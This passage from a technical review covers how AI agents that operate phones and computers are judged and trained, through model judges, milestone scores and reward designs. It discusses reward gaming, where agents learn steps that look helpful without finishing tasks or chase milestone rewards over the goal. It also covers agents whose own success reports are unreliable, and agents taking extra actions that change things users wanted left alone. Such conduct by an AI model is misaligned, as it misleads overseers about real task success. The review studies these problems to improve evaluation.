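The judge can also change the machine it inspects. The script runs after the judge has finished so that both evaluate the same state. But if the judge accidentally undid the agent's work and then reported that the task was unfinished, the script would also mark it unfinished. The scripts counted 171 finished runs when they ran after the screenshot-only judges, which can't change anything, and 152 when they ran after the GPT-5.5 judge, although the recorded actions were the same. The paper attributes such differences to the judges' actions and to imperfect replay of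 the recordings.

In a separate test, the researchers generated 855 new tasks and had an agent attempt a random sample of 100. The judge's verdicts matched human annotators' labels on 94 of the runs.

### Letting the judge abstain

*VeriCUA* also describes a judge that looks for evidence after the run, but this judge can only read from the device. It first explores the apps and files to find where each app keeps its data, then writes a list of mandatory and optional requirements. If the task is to save a note, the judge may find the folder where the app normally puts notes, but it shouldn't require the note to be there unless the user asked for that location.

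The judge distinguishes three sources of evidence:

| Source | What the judge reads | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | Screenshots, actions and the agent's reasoning | What the agent saw and tried to do |
| Current screen | A new screenshot or interface tree | What the app displays after the run |
| Stored data | Files, databases and settings | Whether a result persists |

The agent's own report of success is never enough to confirm a requirement. When the judge has access to the device, it marks a requirement as met if at least one reading of stored data confirms it, and as unmet only if two separate checks contradict it. Otherwise the requirement remains unknown.

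The run succeeds if every mandatory requirement is met and fails if any is unmet. If none is unmet but some are unknown, the judge abstains, so it doesn't treat missing evidence as proof of failure. In the experiments' accuracy figures, however, an abstention counts as a failed run.

In one AndroidWorld task, the user asked for one video and the agent recorded three. A screenshot judge and a generated checking script both passed the run. VeriCUA's judge counted the new videos in the phone's media store and rejected the run. Its instructions are to treat quantities as exact, so it catches extra results that checking only that a video exists would miss.

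On AndroidWorld, this judge was 90.5 per cent accurate, with a reported false positive rate of 7.7 per cent. The generated scripts were 82.4 per cent accurate, with a reported false positive rate of 16.9 per cent. The published precision, recall and accuracy imply that there were 74 runs, that the agent finished the task in 33 of them, and that the judge wrongly passed three runs and the scripts eight. The false positive rates should therefore be 7.3 and 19.5 per cent. The judge was right on six more runs than the scripts, which is encouraging, though the test was small.

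The judge reached a verdict on 61 runs and was right on 58. All three errors were false positives. It abstained on the other 13 runs, four of which were finished. A person who reviewed only those 13 could recover the four finished runs, but the three false positives would remain.

Most of this depends on access to stored data. When the judge could inspect only the interface, it reached a verdict on 45 per cent of the runs instead of 82 per cent, and its overall accuracy fell to 77.0 per cent. The number of false positives stayed at three. Results for closed commercial apps will probably be closer to these.

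The reference labels for AndroidWorld, OSWorld and ScienceBoard, a set of tasks in scientific software, come from each benchmark's own checking programs. On OSWorld, the judge had 28 false positives in 361 runs, but the paper attributes about 18 of them to mistakes by OSWorld's programs. If so, the false positive rate was about 5 per cent instead of 14.

The paper also examines 81 recorded runs on which the judge and the official label disagreed. Another model, which saw neither verdict, agreed with the judge in 51 cases and the label in 20, and was unsure about 10. This suggests that many of the labels are wrong, but the evidence is itself a model's judgment. Because the check covers only disagreements, it also can't detect cases where the judge and the official program made the same mistake.

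### Unnecessary conditions and stronger models

A model that writes the conditions as well as checking them can make the same mistakes that human annotators make when choosing conditions. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (April 2026) describes several that its researchers found while developing the Universal Verifier, a judge for web tasks.

Models often added "phantom criteria", requirements that the user never stated and the task didn't need. They also wrote overlapping criteria, so the agent lost points several times for one early mistake. When a model wrote the criteria and scored the agent in a single step, it tended to fit the criteria to whatever the agent had done. The researchers therefore had the model write the criteria from the task alone, before giving it the run.

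Some criteria apply only in certain circumstances. If the user asks for organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if the shop has no organic ones, an agent can't satisfy both. The Universal Verifier marks such criteria as conditional and drops those that the screenshots show to be irrelevant. WebCanvas can't do this because its key nodes are fixed. The Universal Verifier also searches separately for actions the user didn't request, such as adding a warranty.

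To find evidence in a long run, the verifier scores every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion, then examines the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. This avoids A3's arbitrary windows without overloading the verifier with all the screenshots at once.

The study compared this verifier with WebJudge and with WebVoyager's model judge. People labelled 140 runs of the agent Fara-7B on one set of tasks and 106 on Online-Mind2Web. The table shows each judge's false positive rate and its false negative rate, the share of successful runs that it marked as failed.

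| Judge and model | False positives, 140 runs (%) | False negatives, 140 runs (%) | False positives, 106 runs (%) | False negatives, 106 runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45 | 24 | 60 | 12 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10 | 44 | 28 | 18 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22 | 33 | 40 | 12 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7 | 57 | 26 | 29 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1 | 32 | 8 | 31 |

Switching to a newer model, GPT-5.2, made WebVoyager's judge and WebJudge much stricter. On the 140 runs, it cut the WebVoyager judge's false positive rate from 45 to 10 per cent but raised its false negative rate from 24 to 44 per cent. On the 106 runs, the switch removed more than half of the false positives with a smaller rise in false negatives. The false negative rates for those runs are imprecise because the agent finished its task in only about 17 of them.

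When all three judges used the same model, the Universal Verifier had far fewer false positives than either of the others on both sets, so its procedure mattered as well as its model. But it still marked as failures about three in ten runs that had finished the task. It is therefore better suited to finding successes that can be trusted than to estimating how often an agent succeeds.

Human labels are an imperfect standard for these tasks too. On the 106 runs, Cohen's kappa was 0.58 between the verifier and the human labels, and 0.53 to 0.57 between the human annotators. After seeing the verifier's reasoning, annotators changed 16.6 per cent of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. The study attributes these changes to failures the annotators had missed. That may be true of some, but annotators may also have deferred to a confident explanation.

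### Flexibility, error and cost

The judges' error rates can be set beside those of LlamaTouch's fixed matching, though the tasks and agents differ.

| Check | Source of the labels | False positives (%) | False negatives (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaTouch | People | 4 | 21 |
| *Interactive Reward Agent*, GPT-5.5 | Task scripts | 5 | 22 |
| *VeriCUA*, AndroidWorld | Official programs | 7 | 12 |
| *VeriCUA*, OSWorld | Official programs | 14 | 29 |
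| *VeriCUA*, ScienceBoard | Official programs | 5 | 40 |
| Universal Verifier, 140 runs | People | 1 | 32 |
| Universal Verifier, 106 runs | People | 8 | 31 |

These model judges mostly reject as many finished runs as exact matching does, or more, even though a model can recognize a reworded message or an unfamiliar layout. This is because they require positive evidence for every condition and often can't find it. Weak agents also helped keep LlamaTouch's false positive rate down, because their failures were often obvious. A model judge is therefore useful mainly because it works on tasks and apps for which nobody has written a check, not because it makes fewer mistakes.

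Gathering evidence uses more tokens, the units of text and image data that a model processes, than judging a few screenshots. The Interactive Reward Agent with GPT-5.5 used an average of 59,500 tokens, while the screenshot-only judge used about 3,000. Half of the agent's evaluations needed fewer than 15,000 tokens, so a few difficult cases account for much of the total.

The judge in *VeriCUA* seems to improve on a single model call mainly on difficult runs. On 1,019 recorded runs with human labels from OSReward, the paper reports 87.2 per cent accuracy for the judge using Gemini 3 Flash, and 87.0 per cent for a single call to the same model with only the last few screenshots. On the 284 hardest runs, the judge reached 70.4 per cent and the single call 57.0 per cent. But a single call to the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 reached 69.7 per cent on the hardest runs and 89.7 per cent on the full set.

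For recorded runs, a tester may therefore do as well by paying for a better model as by building a more elaborate procedure, though neither can recover evidence missing from the recording.

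## Scoring partial progress and training agents on milestones

Pass-or-fail scoring gives the same result to an agent that never opened the right app and one that missed a single filter. A list of essential states allows a finer score, because the program already checks which of them the agent reached. Testers use partial scores to compare agents on tasks that few agents finish, and developers use the scores as rewards in training.

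### Three partial scores for one run

WebCanvas gives the agent a point for each key node it reaches. The completion rate is the share of the available points that the agent earned. Pan and colleagues also define an efficiency score,

ES = L / P

where L is the number of steps the agent took and P the number of points it earned. This is the average number of steps per key node, so a lower score is better. A3's essential state achieved rate is the share of the essential states that the model judge credits to the agent. It is the same fraction as the completion rate, with a different kind of annotation and a different matcher.

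A3's example task, finding a one-way flight from Beijing to Shanghai for two adults on 20 February, can illustrate all three. In an invented run, the agent takes 12 steps and forgets to change the number of adults.

| Essential state | Reached at step |
|---|---|
| Booking.com is open | 1 |
| One-way flight is selected | 3 |
| Departure city is Beijing | 5 |
| Arrival city is Shanghai | 7 |
| Date is 20 February | 10 |
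| Number of adults is two | never |
| Search results are displayed | 12 |

The agent reached six of the seven states, so the task counts as failed, but its essential state achieved rate is 86 per cent. If the same seven states were used as key nodes, its completion rate would also be 86 per cent, and its efficiency score would be 12/6, or two steps per node.

An annotator could also have described this task with fewer states. A two-state list might require Booking.com to be open and to show results for the right flight and passengers. A one-state list would require only the results. The next table compares the 12-step run with one in which the agent opens Booking.com and stops.

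| List | 12-step run: states reached (%) | 12-step run: steps per state | One-step run: states reached (%) | One-step run: steps per state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | 86 | 2 | 14 | 1 |
| Two states | 50 | 12 | 50 | 1 |
| One state | 0 | undefined | 0 | undefined |

Both runs fail with every list, but their partial scores depend on the number of states in the list. With the two-state list, an agent that nearly found the flight gets the same partial score as one that gave up immediately. The agent that gave up gets a better efficiency score with either list, because it stopped before doing anything difficult. Efficiency scores are therefore easier to interpret for runs that finished the task.

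A benchmark's overall score also depends on how it averages its tasks. If an agent reaches six of seven states in one task and neither of the two states in another, the average of the two task scores is 43 per cent. Pooling the states gives six of nine, or 67 per cent, because the task with more states then has more weight.

### How partial scores can mislead

Two older agents scored higher on partial progress than on finished tasks. In 2024, GPT-4 had a completion rate of 48.8 per cent on WebCanvas' test set but finished 23.1 per cent of the tasks. In A3's 2025 results, UI-TARS reached 46.5 per cent of the essential states but finished 16.9 per cent of the tasks according to the hand-written functions, or 21.9 per cent according to the model judges.

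The averages could suggest that the agents typically got about halfway through a task. But every finished run contributes 100 per cent. If the WebCanvas figure is an average over tasks, GPT-4's unfinished runs reached only

(48.8 − 23.1) / (100 − 23.1) ≈ 33 per cent

of their key nodes. The same calculation also gives roughly a third for UI-TARS.

Some of those states take almost no skill to reach. A3's prompt for generating essential states rules out trivial ones, such as the device being unlocked, but its example begins with being in the Booking.com app. An agent can reach that state with a single action and earn the same credit as for setting the date, which may take several actions on a calendar.

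A3's results by difficulty suggest that this matters. None of the six agents finished any of the hard tasks, but UI-TARS reached 41.8 per cent of the states in them. It reached a slightly lower share, 40.1 per cent, in the medium tasks, even though it finished 9.1 to 15.6 per cent of those. Two other agents also had higher partial scores on the hard tasks than on the medium ones. One likely reason is that hard tasks often add a difficult final step to several easy ones. In one hard task, the agent must search for hotel rooms in Beijing for given dates, sort them by price and report the lowest price. It can reach most of the states before it gets to the difficult part.

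Partial scores can still show differences between agents that success rates don't. In a sample of 40 WebCanvas tasks, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each finished four. GPT-4 missed exactly one key node in another six tasks and GPT-3.5 in another three, so GPT-4 came close to finishing more tasks. Seeing which node an agent missed is also more useful to a developer than the average score.

But completion rate and success rate can rank agents differently. Claude 3 Opus had a higher completion rate than Mixtral-8x22B (40.3 against 37.2 per cent) but a lower success rate (14.4 against 17.3 per cent). The difference in success rate could be due to chance, since Mixtral's varied by about four points between repeated experiments. Even so, a user who needs finished tasks would have no reason to prefer Opus for its higher completion rate.

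The choice of score affects one of Pan and colleagues' conclusions. They added a second model that commented on the agent's progress and decided when the task was complete. In one version, this model received guidance based on human annotations, including all the key nodes. The table shows the results on 130 tasks, with GPT-4 as both the agent and the second model.

| Setup | Completion rate (%) | Steps per key node | Success rate (%) |
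|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 46.9 | 3.77 | 16.9 |
| With guided second model | 52.3 | 3.27 | 12.3 |

Pan and colleagues conclude that the guidance improved performance. The completion rate and efficiency score did improve, but the number of finished tasks fell from 22 to 16. The drop could be chance, or the second model may have stopped some runs too early. The higher completion rate is also weak evidence of a better agent, because the guidance listed the nodes used to calculate it.

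### Failures between milestones

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) object in *How GUI Agents Fail* that any score based on milestones misses what happens between them. An agent that goes straight from one milestone to the next gets the same completion rate as one that reaches the same milestones after opening the wrong menu and repeating the same two taps. The detour matters if it changes something the user wanted left alone. It also matters when a company uses the agent to test an app, because the extra actions distort the logs and performance measurements.

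The GraceBench benchmark has 169 tasks in ten mobile apps. For each app, an agent explores the interface and builds a graph of its screens and actions, which people then review. Each task uses the part of the graph that contains the valid routes to its goal. During a test, GraceBench records a video of the phone, and a model matches each step to the graph. The model labels the step as on the path, a deviation, a recovery from a deviation, or stagnation, meaning nothing useful changed.

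Eleven models attempted every task once with a short instruction and once with a detailed one. Of the 1,294 successful runs, 663 (51.24 per cent) contained at least one deviation or loop. Deviations occurred in 36.78 per cent of successes with detailed instructions and 46.11 per cent of those with short ones.

These figures support the objection, but they don't show that half the successes were unsafe or even clumsy. A step counts as a deviation if it leaves the part of the graph prepared for the task, so a valid route missing from the graph would be counted. Opening a wrong menu and closing it also counts, although many users wouldn't mind. WebCanvas' efficiency score would also reflect some of this behaviour, since a loop adds steps without adding key nodes, but it wouldn't show where the loop was or whether the extra actions did any harm.

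GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate, 63.9 per cent with both kinds of instruction, but the lowest score for recovering from deviations. Zhang, Liang and colleagues take this as evidence that a high success rate can hide weak recovery. However, the model deviated less often than most of the others and may have done so mainly in difficult situations, so the comparison isn't entirely fair.

GraceBench's completion rate is the share of "required" transitions that the agent made. With short instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rate was 62.6 per cent, lower than its success rate of 63.9 per cent. This would be impossible if every successful run had made every required transition, because each success would then count as 100 per cent completion. So either some of the "required" transitions were unnecessary, or the evaluation contained errors.

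### Milestones as rewards

The simplest reward for reinforcement learning is 1 for a finished task and 0 for an unfinished one. On long tasks, a weak agent may fail every attempt and learn nothing.

This is easy to see in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training method. It compares several runs of the same task and gives each run an advantage,

A = (R − mean) / standard deviation

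where R is the run's reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. A positive advantage makes the run's actions more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. If four runs all fail and receive 0, every advantage is 0. If they instead receive 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 for the share of milestones they reached, their advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Training can now reinforce the run that got furthest, although none of them finished.

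Another way to get more frequent feedback is a process reward, in which a model judges whether each step was helpful. This requires many calls to the model, and the agent may learn to take steps that look helpful without finishing the task. Fixing milestones before scoring leaves less to the judge's discretion, but rewarding partial progress can also encourage the wrong behaviour.

### How ADMIRE builds and uses its milestones

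Zheng, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents*, describe ADMIRE, a method that derives milestones from the agent's own successes. They trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL, with three and seven billion parameters, in AndroidWorld. The procedure has four steps:

1. The agent attempts each task eight times, and AndroidWorld's programs determine which runs succeeded.
2. After the first success at a task, GPT-4o reads the actions and screenshots and lists the essential steps. It replaces specific details with placeholders, as in "Input <Name> as the note name".
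3. When the agent succeeds again, GPT-4o compares the new run with the list. It keeps the list unless the new run clearly shows a shorter or better way to do the task.
4. The training program looks for the milestones in each run and calculates the rewards.

The program looks for milestones in order, moving to the next only after finding the current one. It uses embeddings to compare a text description of the agent's action with the current milestone, with a similarity threshold of 0.75. On 500 pairs labelled by people, this method was right 81.3 per cent of the time and took 11 seconds. GPT-4o was right 85.4 per cent of the time but took 780 seconds.

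ADMIRE's milestones are therefore closer to a flexible list of actions than to essential states, so a tap on "Save" can match even if the app saved nothing. The placeholders also remove values that often determine whether the task was done, so typing the wrong name may earn the same credit as typing the right one. During training, AndroidWorld's check of the final result limits the effect of these errors.

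The reward depends on that result. In a successful run, a step that matches a milestone receives its similarity score s as a bonus, and other steps receive none. In a failed run, every step receives credit for overall progress, and steps that match a milestone receive more:

failed run: r = k/K, plus 0.5s if the step matches a milestone

K is the number of milestones, and k is the number the agent reached. The program multiplies the milestone reward by 0.3 and adds the result to the outcome reward, which is 1 or 0. It also subtracts 0.5 from the reward for any step where the agent wrote its action in an invalid format.

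Suppose a run fails after reaching three of four milestones. A step that matches no milestone receives a reward of 0.3 × 0.75, or about 0.23. A step that matches a milestone with a similarity of 0.8 receives 0.3 × (0.75 + 0.4), or about 0.35. In a successful run, the corresponding steps receive 1 and 1.24. Even if a failed run matched every milestone, no step could receive more than 0.45, so steps in a successful run always receive higher rewards.

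At a much higher weight, such as 0.9, a step in a failed run could earn up to 1.35, more than an ordinary step in a successful one. Zheng and colleagues found that performance declined at this weight, which they attribute to the milestone rewards outweighing the goal. They also reduce the weight by 1 per cent in each round of training, but this turned out to be unnecessary.

### What ADMIRE gained

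The table gives success rates on AndroidWorld and on MobileMiniWob++, a set of 92 short tasks in a single simulated app that the agents had not trained on. "Fixed milestones" are human-written lists that nobody updated.

| Reward in training | AndroidWorld, 3B (%) | AndroidWorld, 7B (%) | MobileMiniWob++, 3B (%) | MobileMiniWob++, 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.1 | 32.8 | 52.1 | 57.6 |
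| Outcome only | 26.7 | 39.7 | 55.6 | 51.1 |
| Process | 27.5 | 36.2 | 54.3 | 58.8 |
| Fixed milestones | 28.4 | 41.4 | 55.6 | 63.0 |
| ADMIRE | 31.0 | 44.0 | 57.6 | 61.1 |

Zheng and colleagues emphasise that ADMIRE gained more than ten points over the untrained models on AndroidWorld, but training with the outcome reward alone achieved more than half of that improvement. For the larger model, training with ADMIRE beat training with the outcome reward alone by 4.3 points, or five of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks.

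They also present ADMIRE as especially useful for long tasks. Of AndroidWorld's 21 hard tasks, the larger model completed four (19.0 per cent) with ADMIRE, two (9.5 per cent) with the outcome reward and three (14.3 per cent) before training. These differences of one or two tasks are weak evidence. Speed is a stronger practical advantage. ADMIRE added 12.7 per cent to the time of each training round, while the process reward more than doubled it.

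Updating the milestones helped the smaller model on both benchmarks but made almost no difference to the larger one, which averaged 52.6 per cent across both with updates and 52.2 per cent with fixed human lists. Zheng and colleagues also examined a task in which the agent deletes a note. With a fixed list of four milestones, the agent mostly triggered the first two and rarely the others. They explain that it had learned a different route. The program waits for each milestone before looking for the next, so an agent that skips one also misses all the later ones. If the agent still completed the task, the skipped steps can't have been necessary.

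At the end of training, human experts rated GPT-4o's milestones at 4.42 out of 5 on average, and gave 87.7 per cent of them a 4 or 5. They checked whether the elements existed, whether the order made sense and whether the level of detail was suitable. This is good evidence that GPT-4o rarely made things up, but the raters didn't test whether a different correct route would skip a milestone. They could also give a 4 to a list that split one milestone into two, which would change the progress reward k/K.

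ADMIRE can't write a list of milestones for a task until the agent has completed it at least once. It had milestones for 83.8 per cent of tasks after 100 rounds of training and 92.7 per cent at the end. Partial credit would have been most useful for the remaining tasks, which the agent never finished. Human annotators could supply the missing lists.

### When a finished run skips a state

*UI-Mem* (Xiao, Wang et al., 2026) also rewards partial progress, but judges it separately from whether the task was finished. A vision-language model first describes each screen and action in words. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, then uses the descriptions to judge which of the listed essential states the agent reached and whether it finished the task. It is instructed to count the task as finished if the final outcome shows success, even if the agent skipped some of those states or the record failed to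 capture them.

The progress reward is the share of the listed states that the agent reached, and the program adds it to the outcome reward. With Qwen3-VL-8B on AndroidWorld, adding a progress reward to GRPO raised the success rate from 53.0 to 57.3 per cent. ADMIRE achieved the same 4.3-point gain over the outcome reward with a different model. The full UI-Mem method reached 66.8 per cent, but it also gives the agent advice from earlier runs during training.

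One of Xiao and colleagues' examples shows the risk of rewarding progress. The agent had to create a contact named Chen Yu at the organisation Xiaomi. It entered the organisation but not the name, then saved the contact and received a reward of 0.6. This reward can be useful for training because it distinguishes the run from another that made no progress. But for the user, a contact without a name may be worse than none, because someone has to find and delete it. A milestone score doesn't account for this unless it subtracts points for harmful results.

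UI-Mem needs the rule about skipped states even when the record is complete, because its lists describe a standard route and some states on that route may not be necessary. For renaming a file in the notes app Markor, the list has three states: the agent has selected the file, the rename dialog is open, and the file has its new name. The user asked only for the last. If an annotator had marked all three, LlamaTouch or WebCanvas would fail an agent that renamed the file another way, while UI-Mem would pass it.

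This makes the verdict depend on the language model's judgement of the outcome. Xiao and colleagues report 90.0 per cent accuracy for their two-model judge, against 72.4 per cent when the vision-language model judged the screenshots directly. A fixed rule makes more sense for a state that is plainly necessary, such as the new file name, because the judge could overlook it. States that only describe the usual route can count towards partial credit without affecting the verdict.

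UI-Mem's progress reward still favours the usual route. An agent that renames the file without selecting it or opening the dialog gets full credit for the outcome but only one third of the progress reward. If the other three runs in its group succeed by the usual route with the same amount of advice, the shortcut run gets the lowest reward and therefore a negative advantage, so training makes the shortcut less likely. Giving every finished run full progress credit would remove this penalty.
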